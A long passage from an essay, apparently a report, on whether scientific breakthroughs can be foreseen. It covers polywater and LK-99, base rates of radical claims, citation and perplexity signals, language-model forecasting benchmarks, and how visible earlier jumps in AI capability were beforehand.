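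LK-99 is a compound of lead, copper, phosphorus and oxygen. A South Korean group posted its recipe online along with its claim, and laboratories around the world were soon making samples. By mid-August, researchers had traced a sudden drop in resistance to copper sulphide, an impurity that changes structure near the temperature at which the drop occurred. A German group grew purer crystals, which barely conducted electricity.

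Conflict with accepted theory would have been a poor guide to which claims were false. Physicists doubted fission and cold fusion for much the same reason, that nuclear particles would almost never get through an energy barrier. A reader who rejected both on those grounds would have been right about cold fusion and wrong about fission. Repetition was not a reliable guide either. Laboratories reproduced polywater easily because they reproduced the contamination too, whereas the Roslin group, which really had cloned a sheep, got only one lamb from 277 eggs.

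A reader would have done better to ask whether something ordinary could produce the same signal. Rousseau tested polywater this way by comparing it with his own sweat. In 1934 Noddack had applied the same test to Fermi's claim to have found element 93, showing that many known elements also came out of solution with manganese. A reader could also have asked what else must happen if the claim were true. Fission should have produced enormous electrical pulses, and careful experiments detected them. Such experiments did not detect the large numbers of neutrons that cold fusion should have produced.

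How quickly such checks settled a claim seems to have depended mainly on how easily others could run them. LK-99's recipe was public and its ingredients were cheap. Chemists typically had only micrograms of polywater to analyse, as London South Bank University notes, so they could not easily look for impurities.

These three claims all came with measurements. Noddack's remark, the 1971 plan for PCR and the 2008 suggestion about CRISPR came with none, so a reader had no data to check for contamination. The best comparison would be with other untested suggestions that were false, but most of those disappeared without anyone refuting them.

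### Eight hits and 200 false alarms

Even a very good reader would have been wrong about most of the radical suggestions they judged to be true, because so few such suggestions are. The share of claims of a given kind that are true is their *base rate*. Nobody knows the base rate for radical scientific suggestions, but an invented example shows why it matters.

Suppose that specialists publish 10,000 such suggestions and that 10 are true. A reader flags 80% of the true ones and mistakenly flags 2% of the rest. That makes 8 hits, and about 200 false alarms from the 9,990 false suggestions. The share of flags that are right is then

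8 / (8 + 200) ≈ 4%

That is about 40 times better than picking suggestions at random, but 24 out of 25 flags are still wrong. To improve on this, the reader has to get better at rejecting false suggestions, because getting better at spotting true ones would barely help (see the next table).

| True suggestions flagged | False suggestions flagged | Length of list | Share of list that is right |
|---|---|---|---|
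| 80% | 2% | 208 | 4% |
| 100% | 2% | 210 | 5% |
| 80% | 0.1% | 18 | 44% |

A government could not sensibly reorganise its defences around an entry on a list that is 96% wrong, but it could hire people to check the entries if each check were quick. Frisch needed about two weeks in January 1939 to confirm fission with an ionisation chamber. At that rate, eight physicists could check all 208 entries in a year. Without the list, they would need about 48 years to check all 10,000 suggestions.

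The checks do not have to be perfect. If a test confirms 95% of the true suggestions and only 1% of the false ones, 7 or 8 true suggestions and about 2 false ones will pass, so roughly 80% of those that pass will be right.

Fission suited this approach better than the other discoveries did. Each cloning attempt needed eggs, surrogate ewes and months of pregnancy, and a laboratory that failed with 100 eggs had learned little. Nobody could find out how well the parts of AlphaFold 2 would work together without building something like it. PCR was in between. A biologist with cheap primers could have tried it quickly, but the first attempts at Cetus failed.

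The experimenter also has to know what to look for. Noddack's suggestion could have given the laboratories that covered their uranium with foil a reason to remove the foil.

### Predictions made before the event

For all five discoveries, someone wrote down the right idea before the event, though there is not always a record that anyone expected it to work. These dated documents are the best reply to the objection that every supposed sign is a product of hindsight, because they were written without knowledge of the outcome.

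The clearest records concern protein structure. In December 2018 an anonymous blogger and AlQuraishi each published a forecast with a score and a year, and both forecasts were too cautious. In March 1996, four months before Dolly's birth, Solter said that the way was open to cloning from adult cells.

The record for CRISPR is weaker. Marraffini and Sontheimer's 2008 patent application covered correcting genes in animals and plants, but applicants often claim uses they are unsure about, and the two left gene editing out of their 2010 review. Kleppe and colleagues described PCR in 1971 and were trying it, but nobody seems to have written around 1980 that cheap primers had made their plan practical. Noddack raised the possibility of fission in one sentence, without saying how likely it was. No similar record seems to exist from 1937 or 1938, when theory had made the idea much more plausible.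 Wheeler wrote down his memories of Way's calculation only decades later, so they cannot serve as a record from that time.

Dated records were written without hindsight, but which ones people remember still depends on what happened later. People remember Solter's remark because Dolly followed, and he had earlier been known for the opposite view. The polywater debate also left dated records on both sides. Six weeks after Pethica's warning, Lippincott's team said it was sure polywater was "a new form of water". The more famous scientist was wrong, but a reader in June 1969 would have found only competent scientists disagreeing in print.

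### What a fair test would need

To find out how well readers can pick out true signs, researchers would have to collect readers' forecasts in advance and score all of them. They could take every radical claim published in certain journals in a given year, including those later forgotten, and ask readers to give each claim a probability of being confirmed by a fixed date and name an experiment that could settle it. The researchers would store the dated answers and later count the hits and false alarms. The abstract of Mandel's *Patently Non-Obvious II* recommends a similar separation in patent law, splitting the decision about obviousness into two stages so that someone could assess the problem before learning the solution.

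The reading would be manageable. If one claim in 1,000 is true, the organisers need about 10,000 claims to expect 10 true ones. At ten minutes each, one person could read them in about 1,700 hours, or roughly a working year. The scoring would need care, because a reader who gave every claim a 0.1% chance would be almost perfectly accurate on average without identifying any of the true ones. The organisers should therefore measure how much each reader improves on that baseline.

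The organisers would also have to agree beforehand on what counts as a prediction coming true. Marraffini and Sontheimer's 2008 paper mentioned destroying DNA, so a strict judge might not credit it with predicting gene editing. The organisers would need several deadlines as well. With only a 20-year deadline, Noddack's suggestion would have counted as a hit, but Spemann's would have counted as a false alarm because it took 58 years to come true.

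Few funders would wait that long. A quicker test would be to ask readers to judge old claims without knowing how they turned out. This could work for obscure claims but not for famous ones such as polywater. In principle, a computer program trained only on papers published before a certain date could be tested on both kinds.

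## Can citation patterns or language models spot breakthroughs early?

Citation patterns can pick out research topics likely to win major prizes, often years in advance. They are less useful for anticipating a discovery that nobody has made yet. Language models can often choose the method that researchers will use to solve a stated problem, but in published tests they have been poor at judging whether and when a particular result will appear.

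### Eighteen topics from the 1990s

Davis, Busse and colleagues (2025), a team mainly from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), make the boldest claim for citations. Their paper, *Prediction of transformative breakthroughs in biomedical research*, reports a citation pattern that identifies promising topics up to twelve years before the breakthrough.

The team started from PubMed, the main database of biomedical research. Two papers are linked when a later paper cites both, and papers with many links between them usually concern the same subject. The team mapped these links among some 17 million papers and divided the map into about 50,000 topics. They then redrew the map for each year from 1981 to 2017, using only papers published by then, and matched each topic to its predecessor from the year before. This let them track how each topic grew, split or merged with another.

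Next, the team chose 21 breakthroughs that had won a Nobel, a Lasker Award or a similar prize, and looked for what their topics had in common beforehand. In *Making Our Own Luck*, Willis, a co-author and former NIH official, describes a burst of papers on a new and fast-changing topic, many of which quickly became influential. Townson (2026), in *Mirror mirror on the wall, what is the fairest funding call?*, reports that the best single indicator was the share of a topic's papers that were new since the previous year. Breakthrough topics also merged with other topics unusually often. The team fitted a statistical model to these measures and used it to search for other topics with the same pattern.

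In the data for 1994 to 1997 they found 18 such topics, and Willis reports that 17 of them led to a breakthrough. The 17 include super-resolution microscopy, the directed evolution of enzymes (Nobel Prize, 2018) and the sequencing of the human genome. On average, the signal appeared five years before the discovery. A list of four or five topics a year that is 94% right would be much better than the list in the earlier invented example, which was 4% right.

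The exception was the COX-2 inhibitors, a class of painkillers that includes Vioxx and Celebrex. Their topic met every criterion. Five years after regulators approved Vioxx, researchers linked it to serious cardiovascular complications, and the manufacturer withdrew it. The algorithm had correctly detected scientists' excitement about these drugs, but the scientists had overestimated them, and counting papers and citations cannot reveal that kind of mistake.

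### What counted as a breakthrough, and when did it happen?

The team learned from 21 examples that had all won major prizes, but it judged the 18 test topics by a looser standard, two decades later and knowing what had become of them. Townson notes that two of the 18 have no major award. One is the COX-2 drugs, and the other is presumably a set of questionnaires on the quality of life of people with HIV. Willis counts the questionnaires as an under-recognised breakthrough, although the team found no significant recognition for their developers. Requiring a major award would therefore give a score of 16 out of 18. Requiring a Nobel or a Lasker would lower it further, because the sequencing of the human genome is on the list for a National Medal of Science and a method of repairing aneurysms is there for a surgeons' innovation award.

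A score of 17 out of 18 comes from a small sample. A method that was right only 75% of the time would do at least that well in about one in 25 such tests.

A comparison group would be more informative than a larger sample. Prize committees tend to notice topics that grow quickly and attract citations, so many such topics will win prizes whether or not an algorithm flags them. A test of how much the algorithm adds would need to mix the 18 with other fast-growing topics from the mid-1990s and ask judges who did not know which were which to assess what each had achieved. The pattern is still more informative than journal prestige. Townson reports that 135 ordinary topics appeared, on average, in more highly cited journals than the breakthrough topics did.

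Willis acknowledges that the method may miss some breakthroughs, but nobody has published a count of those that gave no signal. The human genome is also an odd example of a successful warning, because Clauset and his co-authors placed its sequencing towards the expected end of their scale.

Willis's main example is leptin, an appetite-regulating hormone whose discovery the signal came too late to predict. Scientists had noticed a strain of mice with inherited obesity around 1950, and early experiments suggested that an unidentified factor in the blood controlled appetite. Jeffrey Friedman's group identified the gene responsible in 1994, and three papers in 1995 showed that its product was a hormone that controls body weight. The signal appeared in the data for 1996, two years after Friedman found the gene and 14 years before he and Douglas Coleman won a Lasker Award.

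Willis's explanation of the signal suggests that the advance normally comes first. A foundational advance, "or something like it", attracts scientists, who change direction and start citing it. The lead time then depends on which later event one calls the breakthrough. Similarly, the mRNA vaccine summary in NIH's *Historical Predicted Breakthroughs* describes barriers that researchers had already overcome and encouraging results in animals and people. In most of these examples, the method seems to have detected a partial success that specialists had already noticed.

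Such a signal can still help a funding agency, which may notice a promising subject later than specialists do. Katalin Karikó struggled for years to win grants for the work on mRNA that later earned her a Nobel Prize. But the signal would have helped her only after other scientists had followed her into the subject.

The team also flagged topics from 2014 to 2017, whose outcomes are less settled. In replies to readers on the Good Science Project's website, Willis mentions a form of optical imaging that the method flagged from 2016 data and whose developers won a Lasker Award in 2023. Another topic, flagged a year earlier, was the use of mobile phones to deliver healthcare, which most people could have expected without an algorithm.

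Willis has proposed a fairer test, in which a funder would find all the biomedical signals from 2018 to 2023, about 30 topics, and choose half at random for strong support over a decade. This would cost roughly $300 million a year. The funder would compare the two halves after five and ten years. The comparison would mainly show whether the money helped, but the unfunded half would also show how often the signal is right when nobody knows the outcome in advance. If such funding became routine, scientists would have a reason to manufacture the signal. Willis thinks that would be difficult, because no group could easily produce enough citations alone.

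### Drug approvals

Two members of the team, Arabi and Hutchins (2026), used a similar method in *Forecasting novel therapeutic development in biomedical research* to try to predict which topics would later include a trial that the US Food and Drug Administration relied on to approve a new drug. This outcome is easier to check because an approval has a date and a public file, so nobody has to decide in hindsight whether it counts.

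They report an F1 score of 0.84. This score combines precision (P), the share of flagged topics that are right, with recall (R), the share of successful topics that the method flags:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The score runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if both shares are high. Arabi and Hutchins seem to have calculated it on a sample with about as many successful topics as unsuccessful ones. There, a program that flagged every topic would have a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, giving it a score of 0.67. So 0.84 is an improvement, but a smaller one than it appears. Successful topics are also far rarer in the full literature than in the sample, so the same error rates would produce many more false alarms there.

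The lead times for drugs are more impressive than those for prizes. Of 99 approved drugs, about 80% had a topic that gave a signal before approval, and 65% had one at least eight years before. For 29 drugs, Arabi and Hutchins could also find the start date of an important mid-stage trial. In 86% of those cases, the signal came before the trial began, and so before the decisive evidence.

They then checked drugs that had looked promising in mid-stage trials but failed in larger ones. The method had flagged the topics of most of these failures, 13 out of 21 (62%), compared with 81 of the 99 successes (82%). They report that the difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.55). The test they name gives a p-value of about 0.08 on those counts, so the method may be slightly better at separating successes from failures than they suggest.

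Arabi and Hutchins conclude that the signal applies to a line of research, not an individual drug. The cancer drug iniparib was one of the failures, but olaparib and niraparib, two drugs of the same class, later succeeded. Arabi and Hutchins could easily identify the disease from the most common subject terms in each flagged topic, but usually not the drug.

They have also published 43 predictions based on data up to 2025, which anyone can check later. Some will be easy to get right. For example, one concerns disturbances of the body's normal bacteria, the largest topic on the map, so it would be surprising if no new treatment came out of it.

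### Papers that nobody cites

Both methods depend on scientists reacting to a result, but some papers, known as *sleeping beauties*, are hardly cited for years or even decades before they become important. The 1973 report on magnesium and migraine was hardly cited until Swanson drew attention to it. *Comparing scientific and technological impact of biomedical research* (2018) found papers that patents began to cite often after years of neglect. It also found little overlap between the papers most cited by other papers and those most cited by patents, so a search confined to scientific citations can miss work that inventors later find useful.

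The 1971 plan for PCR was one paragraph in a paper about something else. A biologist might have cited the paper for its experiments with DNA polymerase without considering the plan. Citation counts apply to the whole paper, so they would not show whether anyone had noticed the plan.

A burst of interest can also point to the right topic but lead readers to expect the wrong discovery. In the mid-1930s, a similar method might well have flagged the bombardment of uranium with neutrons, a new subject that several laboratories had taken up. Readers would probably have expected more new elements rather than fission, because the papers were about new elements.

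Another approach is to look for combinations of ideas that nobody has tried, as Swanson did by hand. In *Forecasting high-impact research topics via machine learning on evolving knowledge graphs*, Gu and Krenn (2024) recorded when any two of about 38,000 concepts from optics and quantum physics first appeared together in a paper's title or abstract. They trained a neural network on pairs that had not yet appeared together by 2016, then used it to predict which pairs still unconnected in 2019 would earn many citations by 2022.

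Gu and Krenn measured success by the chance that the network would rank a randomly chosen successful pair above a randomly chosen unsuccessful one, where guessing would give 0.5. The network scored above 0.9 in most tests. But researchers never combine the vast majority of pairs, so a network can do well largely by learning which concepts are popular. When Gu and Krenn used only pairs that researchers later combined, and tested whether the network could tell those that would get at least 100 citations from those that would get no more than five, the score fell to about 0.7. They also ranked all 694 million pairs still untried in January 2023. The top pair was "renewable energy" and "cancer cell", which they call a very high-risk bet.

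### Papers that surprise a language model

Citations take time to accumulate, whereas a program can analyse a paper's text on the day it appears. A language model assigns a probability to each word of a text, given the words before it. Perplexity measures how badly the text as a whole fits those expectations. For a text of N words, it is

perplexity = exp[ −(1/N) Σ ln p(wordᵢ | earlier words) ]

A perplexity of 20 means that a language model was, on average, as uncertain about each word as if it had to choose among 20 equally likely words. In *Language Model Perplexity Predicts Scientific Surprise and Transformative Impact*, Zhang and Evans (2025) calculated perplexity for the abstracts of more than two million papers. They chose papers published just after five openly available models were trained, so the models could not have memorised them. To check that the scores reflected ideas and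 not just unusual wording, they replaced words with synonyms, which changed the scores only modestly.

Papers named in year-end lists of breakthroughs had higher perplexity than average, as did papers that a panel of 11 scientists called surprising. Among about 8,000 conference papers with public reviews, the award winners also had higher perplexity. Reviewers of the papers with the highest perplexity used words such as "perhaps" and "might" more often.

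These papers tended to appear in prestigious journals but to receive fewer citations at first. A funder who looked only for bursts of citations could therefore miss them, and perplexity might help find them. Zhang and Evans also found that NIH-funded work tended to have low perplexity, while work funded by DARPA, the US military's agency for speculative research, tended to have high perplexity.

Perplexity is a weak guide to which ideas are right. The most perplexing papers were over-represented among both the most celebrated and the most discounted work, so a high score is a sign that a paper is unusual, not that it is correct. The correlation between perplexity and reviewers' average ratings was as low as 0.03, which would explain about a tenth of 1% of the variation. A mistaken claim such as polywater would presumably have scored highly too. Because the study used abstracts, it would have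 missed the PCR plan.

### CUSP and the four kinds of forecast

In the most direct test, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) asked language models to forecast individual results. For *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, they assembled 4,760 scientific events from January 2024 to March 2026 into a collection called CUSP. Most of the events outside AI came from papers in *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*. The researchers turned the events into 17,429 questions of four types and tested six models on them, the newest of which was OpenAI's GPT-5.4. They scored forecasts on events after each model's *knowledge cutoff*, the date when its training text ends.

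| Task | What the model had to do | GPT-5.4 | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | Judge whether a stated result would appear by a given date | 49.1% right | 50% by guessing; 57% by always answering no |
| Multiple choice | Pick the method that would work from four options | 79.2% right | 25% by guessing |
| Free response | Propose a method | 5.0 out of 10 | 4.2 for the next-best model |
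| Date | Name the month in which the result would appear | 9.5 months late on average | 4.9 to 35.9 months late for the other models |

GPT-5.4 was good at recognising a promising route but could not tell real advances from false ones. It was also much better at choosing a method than at proposing one. When the models had to suggest their own methods, they usually proposed something feasible but different from what the scientists had done. GPT-5.4 scored highest for how closely its proposals matched the real methods, but its score was only 3.3 out of 10.

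The yes-or-no score needs careful interpretation because the questions are extremely specific. One was whether researchers would show, by December 2025, that a certain kind of opioid compound strengthens pain relief in mice without worsening the effects on breathing and the heart. GPT-5.4 answered no, on the grounds that such a narrow finding was unlikely to appear by then, but it had appeared. The questions whose correct answer was no were made by altering real results, and GPT-5.4 wrongly answered yes to the altered version of this one. Questions like these test whether a model can predict the details of an experiment, which is harder than judging whether, say, a practical gene editor is likely within five years.

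GPT-5.4 did hardly any better on events from before its cutoff, getting 50.3% right, even though it could have read about those results in training. Trouble with the fine detail of the questions may therefore partly explain its low score on later events, which is not purely a failure of foresight.

Selection partly explains why the predicted dates were too late. GPT-5.4's training data ended in August 2025 and the events ended in March 2026, so every correct date fell within about seven months of its cutoff. A result that the model correctly expected in 2027 could not have been in the test. Any forecaster who did not know when the test ended would have tended to guess too late. The same selection explains why guessing the average date of the events beat every model by a wide margin, since a real forecaster could not know that average. Still, Wu and colleagues also asked some questions whose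 answers nobody yet knew, and every model guessed too late on one about when AI agents would reach a certain score on a test of computer use.

### Would more reading have helped?

A model might forecast badly because it lacks information from the relevant literature, or because it cannot infer what that literature implies. To separate these explanations, Wu and colleagues tested the models on 500 of the events in three ways: without web search, with search limited to material from before the cutoff, and with unrestricted search that could find the answer.

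The older literature generally helped. For events before the cutoff, it accounted for most of the possible improvement, so the models had evidently not fully used what was available in training. For events after the cutoff, it usually helped much less than unlimited search. On a 0-to-1 scale of date accuracy, the older literature raised GPT-5.4's score by 0.07, and unlimited search raised it by another 0.44.

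The second figure is hard to interpret because it compares forecasting with looking up the answer, a gap no forecaster could close completely. A comparison with people gives a better idea of what was possible. Wu and colleagues gave people and GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, the same evidence on 100 advances in AI. People answered 73% of the yes-or-no questions correctly, compared with 52.5% for GPT-4o. On multiple-choice questions, people scored 67% and GPT-4o 40%.

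So the evidence available before the event seemed to contain useful signs that GPT-4o missed. However, the participants answered after many of the events had happened. They were supposed to skip any they recognised, but half-remembered outcomes may still have influenced some of them, as Fischhoff's students were influenced by what they knew even when they tried to ignore it. Wu and colleagues did not compare people with GPT-5.4, which was far better than GPT-4o at choosing methods.

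GPT-5.4 is no longer among the strongest models, so current ones may do better on all four tasks. Comparing it with GPT-4o gives some idea of where to expect progress. From GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, the score on multiple-choice questions rose from 53% to 79%, while the score on yes-or-no questions fell slightly, from 52% to 49%. GPT-5.4's proposals were more than twice as specific, by the researchers' scoring, but only modestly closer to what scientists did.

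### Predicting the next papers

Each CUSP question specifies the advance to consider. Someone watching for surprises must also think of the advance. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?*, tested language models on this task with a benchmark called IdeaForecastBench. For 52 topics in machine learning and 12 monthly starting dates, a model received earlier papers and proposed five research ideas. A second model then judged whether any paper from roughly the next three months matched one of the ideas.

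The best system had at least one match in 95% of the 624 cases. It used Qwen2.5-14B, a fairly small model from Alibaba, and beat GPT-4.1, which managed 76%. Some of that advantage probably came from Qwen's ideas being vaguer. They averaged about 6.5 on a scale of generality from 0 to 12, while GPT-4.1's averaged about 3.6. Across all the forecasts that Li and colleagues rated, the broadest ideas found a match 41% of the time and the narrowest 21%. The models may also have seen some of the later papers in training. When people judged matches in an earlier version of the study, they barely agreed with one another, so it is unclear what counts as a correct forecast.

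A model forecasts better when it first summarizes recent work. GPT-4.1 found a match 49% of the time when it worked directly from recent abstracts, and 76% when it worked from a one-paragraph summary.

*PreScience* (2026), from the non-profit AI institute Ai2, gave models much more information, telling them who had written a real paper and which earlier work it built on, and asked them to write its abstract. The best model, GPT-5, scored about 5.6 out of 10 for similarity to the real abstract. In a separate task, models predicted how many citations each paper would receive in its first year, and they were least accurate on the highly cited papers.

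The researchers at Ai2 also simulated a year of AI research, adding each month's invented papers to the literature the model used for the next. Each invented paper differed from earlier work about as much as a real paper would, but the invented papers grew more and more alike. The model had varied teams and sources to work with, so the narrowing came from how it generated ideas. This is a serious weakness in a tool for anticipating surprises, because a model that keeps returning to the most likely ideas will seldom propose one that few people expect.

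### A use that these tests leave out

So far, these tools are better at finding active topics and plausible routes than at predicting events and dates. That might be enough to help spot one of the strongest signs in the five cases, an old idea whose main obstacle has just been removed. A language model could list the unproven suggestions in the literature and the obstacle to each, then compare the list with new papers every month. In 1980, such a comparison might have connected the 1971 plan for PCR with the falling cost of primers.

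None of these studies asked a model to do this. GPT-5.4 was good at matching problems with methods, which suggests that a model could find many such connections, but its yes-or-no answers suggest that it could not reliably predict which ones would work. Specialists would still have to choose which to test, so the list would be most useful in fields where tests are quick.

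## Were earlier jumps in AI visible in published papers?

Researchers had published the methods behind several large jumps in AI one to two and a half years before each jump. Readers could seldom tell from those papers how well a method would work with more data, more computing power or a part it still lacked, so they often predicted dates years later than the actual ones. In 2026, the warning before one famous result was only about six weeks.

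### Four jumps, 2012 to 2024

In the ImageNet contest, programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. An answer counted as wrong if the right category was not among a program's five best guesses. The winner's error rate was 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011, so extending the trend would have given about 23% for 2012. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto reached 15.3% with a deep neural network trained on two graphics chips. The runner-up's rate was 26.2%, slightly worse than the previous year's winning rate. As in the protein contest of 2020, the trend predicted the established teams' results better than the newcomer's.

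Dan Cireșan and colleagues at IDSIA, a Swiss laboratory, had already trained networks of this kind on graphics chips. In August 2011 they won a contest to recognise German traffic signs, with an error rate of 0.54% against 1.16% for people. But each picture showed a single, neatly framed sign, and there were only 43 types, so vision researchers could reasonably doubt that the method would work on ordinary photographs. In the spring of 2012 Yann LeCun, who had pioneered these networks in the 1980s, withdrew a paper from a leading vision conference because he thought its reviewers were prejudiced against such networks.

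In May 2014 Rémi Coulom, who wrote one of the best programs for the board game Go, told *Wired* that a program might beat a top professional in "maybe ten years". That December Chris Maddison and three colleagues at Google and DeepMind reported a neural network that predicted experts' moves correctly 55% of the time. It played without looking ahead, yet beat an older program in 97% of games and matched one that simulated about a million positions per move.

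A reader could have guessed the next step, which was to let such a network suggest moves and use a search to check where they led. AlphaGo did this, with a second network to estimate who was winning. In January 2016 DeepMind announced that AlphaGo had beaten the European champion 5–0 the previous October. Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, expected to beat it 5–0 or 4–1, but in March he lost 4–1. AlphaGo had improved during the five months since the games the public had seen.

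GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of May 2020, followed a *measured trend*. In December 2017 Joel Hestness and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu showed that a network's error falls along a predictable curve as its training data grow. In January 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI fitted similar curves to language models. For a model with N parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and enough data, they found

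loss ∝ N^−0.076

where loss is the logarithm of perplexity. GPT-2, from 2019, had 1.5 billion parameters and GPT-3 had 175 billion, or 117 times as many. A reader who guessed that OpenAI would build something that large could have calculated a loss about 30% lower, since 117^−0.076 is about 0.70.

The curve did not show what a model with a lower loss could do. GPT-3 could add two-digit numbers almost perfectly after seeing a few examples, while a version with 13 billion parameters got two-digit arithmetic right only about half the time. In January 2020, the psychologist Gary Marcus had argued that GPT-2's mistakes were a reason to invest in different approaches.

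Reasoning models write out a long chain of working before they answer. OpenAI announced the first prominent one, o1, in September 2024. It solved 74% of the problems on a qualifying exam for the US mathematical olympiad, compared with 12% for the company's earlier model GPT-4o. Eric Zelikman and colleagues had published a version of the idea in March 2022. In their method, STaR, a model writes out its working for each problem it attempts. The researchers train the model on the attempts that reach the right answer, then repeat the process. A fairly small model trained this way matched one about 30 times larger on a test of common sense.

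Some specialists still expected language models to fail at such tasks. In February 2024 the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues argued that these models cannot plan by themselves. Seven months later his group gave block-stacking puzzles to an early version of o1, which solved about 98%, compared with 63% for the best ordinary model. Kambhampati could fairly reply that o1 was a different kind of system, but his claim, like McGrath and Solter's about cloning, was sound only in its narrow form.

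| Jump | Published precursor | Kind | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image recognition, October 2012 | Traffic-sign contest, August 2011 | Partial success | 14 months |
| AlphaGo beats Lee, March 2016 | Move-predicting networks, December 2014 | Partial success, available parts | 15 months |
| GPT-3, May 2020 | Scaling curves, December 2017 | Measured trend | 29 months |
| Reasoning models, September 2024 | STaR, March 2022 | Partial success | 30 months |

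*Stated ideas* were of little use, because people had been proposing neural networks for almost every task since the 1980s. *Unexplained results* hardly mattered either, since AI had no accepted theory for them to contradict. *Unpublished knowledge* did matter, as Lee found.

A specialist could have learned from the four papers in the table how the jump might happen, and from three of them roughly that it would happen. Those papers also had many rivals that look less impressive now. In 2017, for example, Hinton's "capsule networks" attracted wide attention as a better way to recognise images, but they never replaced ordinary networks.

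### The MATH test and the Mathematical Olympiad

In 2021 Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published MATH, a set of 12,500 competition problems on which the best model they tried scored 6.9%. That August Jacob Steinhardt, a co-author, commissioned professional forecasters to predict future scores. Their median forecasts were 12.7% for June 2022 and about 50% for June 2025, which Steinhardt found surprisingly high. The actual score at the end of June 2022 was 50.3%, about what they had forecast for three years later.

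Google's Minerva model achieved that score. Google built it by further training a language model with 540 billion parameters on scientific papers and mathematical web pages. Minerva scored 33.6% when prompted to write out its working. Having it solve each problem many times and taking its most common answer added another 17 points. Researchers had described the prompting method in January 2022 and the voting method that March, so the forecasters of 2021 had neither. Their mistake was closer to what Clarke called a failure of imagination than to what he called a failure of nerve.

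Forecasts of AI performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best secondary-school students, were also too low. Early in 2022 two AI safety researchers, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, recorded their disagreement over whether an AI would win a gold medal by 2025. Christiano put the chance below 8% and Yudkowsky above 16%. Later that year the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked AI specialists, who put the chance at 8.6%, and superforecasters, who put it at 2.3%. FRI's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* describes superforecasters as people who did exceptionally well in earlier geopolitical forecasting contests. In July 2025 a Google DeepMind model scored 35 points out of 42, enough for gold, and OpenAI reported the same score for its own model.

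The one good public sign came in July 2024, when DeepMind's systems scored 28 points on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems, one short of gold, although people had to translate the problems into a formal language and the systems took up to three days to solve some. Days before the 2025 gold-medal announcements, though, a group called MathArena tested publicly available models on that year's problems, and the best earned about 31% of the points, too few even for bronze. Google and OpenAI had achieved their gold-medal results with models that outsiders could not yet test.

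Forecasters sometimes expect AI to advance faster than it does. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 11 predictions about AI, of which five had come due by September 2026. Only the one about the Olympiad gold came true. The other four were too optimistic about AI, including predictions that it would make radiologists obsolete and that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The site deliberately picks the most prominent predictions, so they are probably bolder than most. Still, a reader could not have corrected for experts' errors simply by making every predicted date earlier.

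### Why steady progress can look sudden

Jumps in AI are hard to foresee partly because improvements in per-step accuracy compound over a long task. If a task needs ten correct steps in a row and a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, it completes the task with probability p^10. Raising p from 80% to 95% raises the success rate from about 11% to 60%.

| Accuracy per step | Success on 10 steps | Success on 50 steps |
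|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11% | Almost 0% |
| 90% | 35% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 60% | 8% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% |

A test that counted only finished 50-step tasks would show almost no progress as accuracy on each step rose from 80% to 90%, then a large jump between 95% and 99%. This calculation is too simple for real models, which can correct their mistakes, but the pattern is common.

Researchers have disagreed since 2022 about how much of the suddenness of AI's jumps comes from this kind of scoring. In June 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues listed dozens of abilities that large language models had and small ones lacked. They called an ability "emergent" if nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. GPT-3's arithmetic was one of their examples.

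In April 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied that many such abilities were a "mirage". When they gave partial credit for sums that were nearly right, arithmetic scores rose steadily instead of leaping. They found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities reported on one large collection of tests appeared under just two scoring methods, one of which gave credit only for exact matches. By scoring image networks more harshly, they also made those networks seem to acquire abilities suddenly.

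There are two good replies. First, people usually care about finished tasks, and a program with one wrong line may not run, so a jump in the strict score can be a jump in usefulness. Second, some jumps appear even under smoother measures. In 2024 Zhengxiao Du and colleagues used such measures and still found tasks on which models did no better than guessing until their loss fell below a certain value.

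The dispute is now mostly about how often someone can find a smooth measure beforehand. OpenAI did so in one case, when it predicted GPT-4's success rate on a set of programming problems from models that had used at most a thousandth of the computing power. Schaeffer and his co-authors are probably right about most of the arithmetic examples, but they chose their smoother measures after seeing the leaps. A forecaster also has to know the steps, which is easy for a sum but impossible for a theorem that nobody has proved.

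### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, a test the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, gives AI systems unfamiliar interactive puzzles without stating the rules or the goal. The best models scored under 1% at launch.

| 2026 | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| March, best models | Under 1% | – |
| September, GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November, GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The setup, or harness, is the software that passes information between the model and the puzzle. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes a standard harness in which the model can carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) attributes the 99.9% score to OpenAI's own harness. The same model therefore gained 37 points from the software around it, and November's perfect score was only a tenth of a point higher than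 September's.

The standard score better measures what a model can do without help, while the adapted score better reflects what a company could build with it, which may matter more to a government. A reader who followed only one score would have misjudged either how fast performance improved or why.

A new test has no past scores to extrapolate from, so the best available guide was how AI had done on similar tests. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 model passed 75% on the first ARC test, on which language models had done poorly for years. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score in the annual competition on its successor, ARC-AGI-2, rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026. Someone who knew the first of these results in March could sensibly have expected ARC-AGI-3 to be beaten within a year or two, though six months would still have been a bold forecast.

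### The Riemann hypothesis

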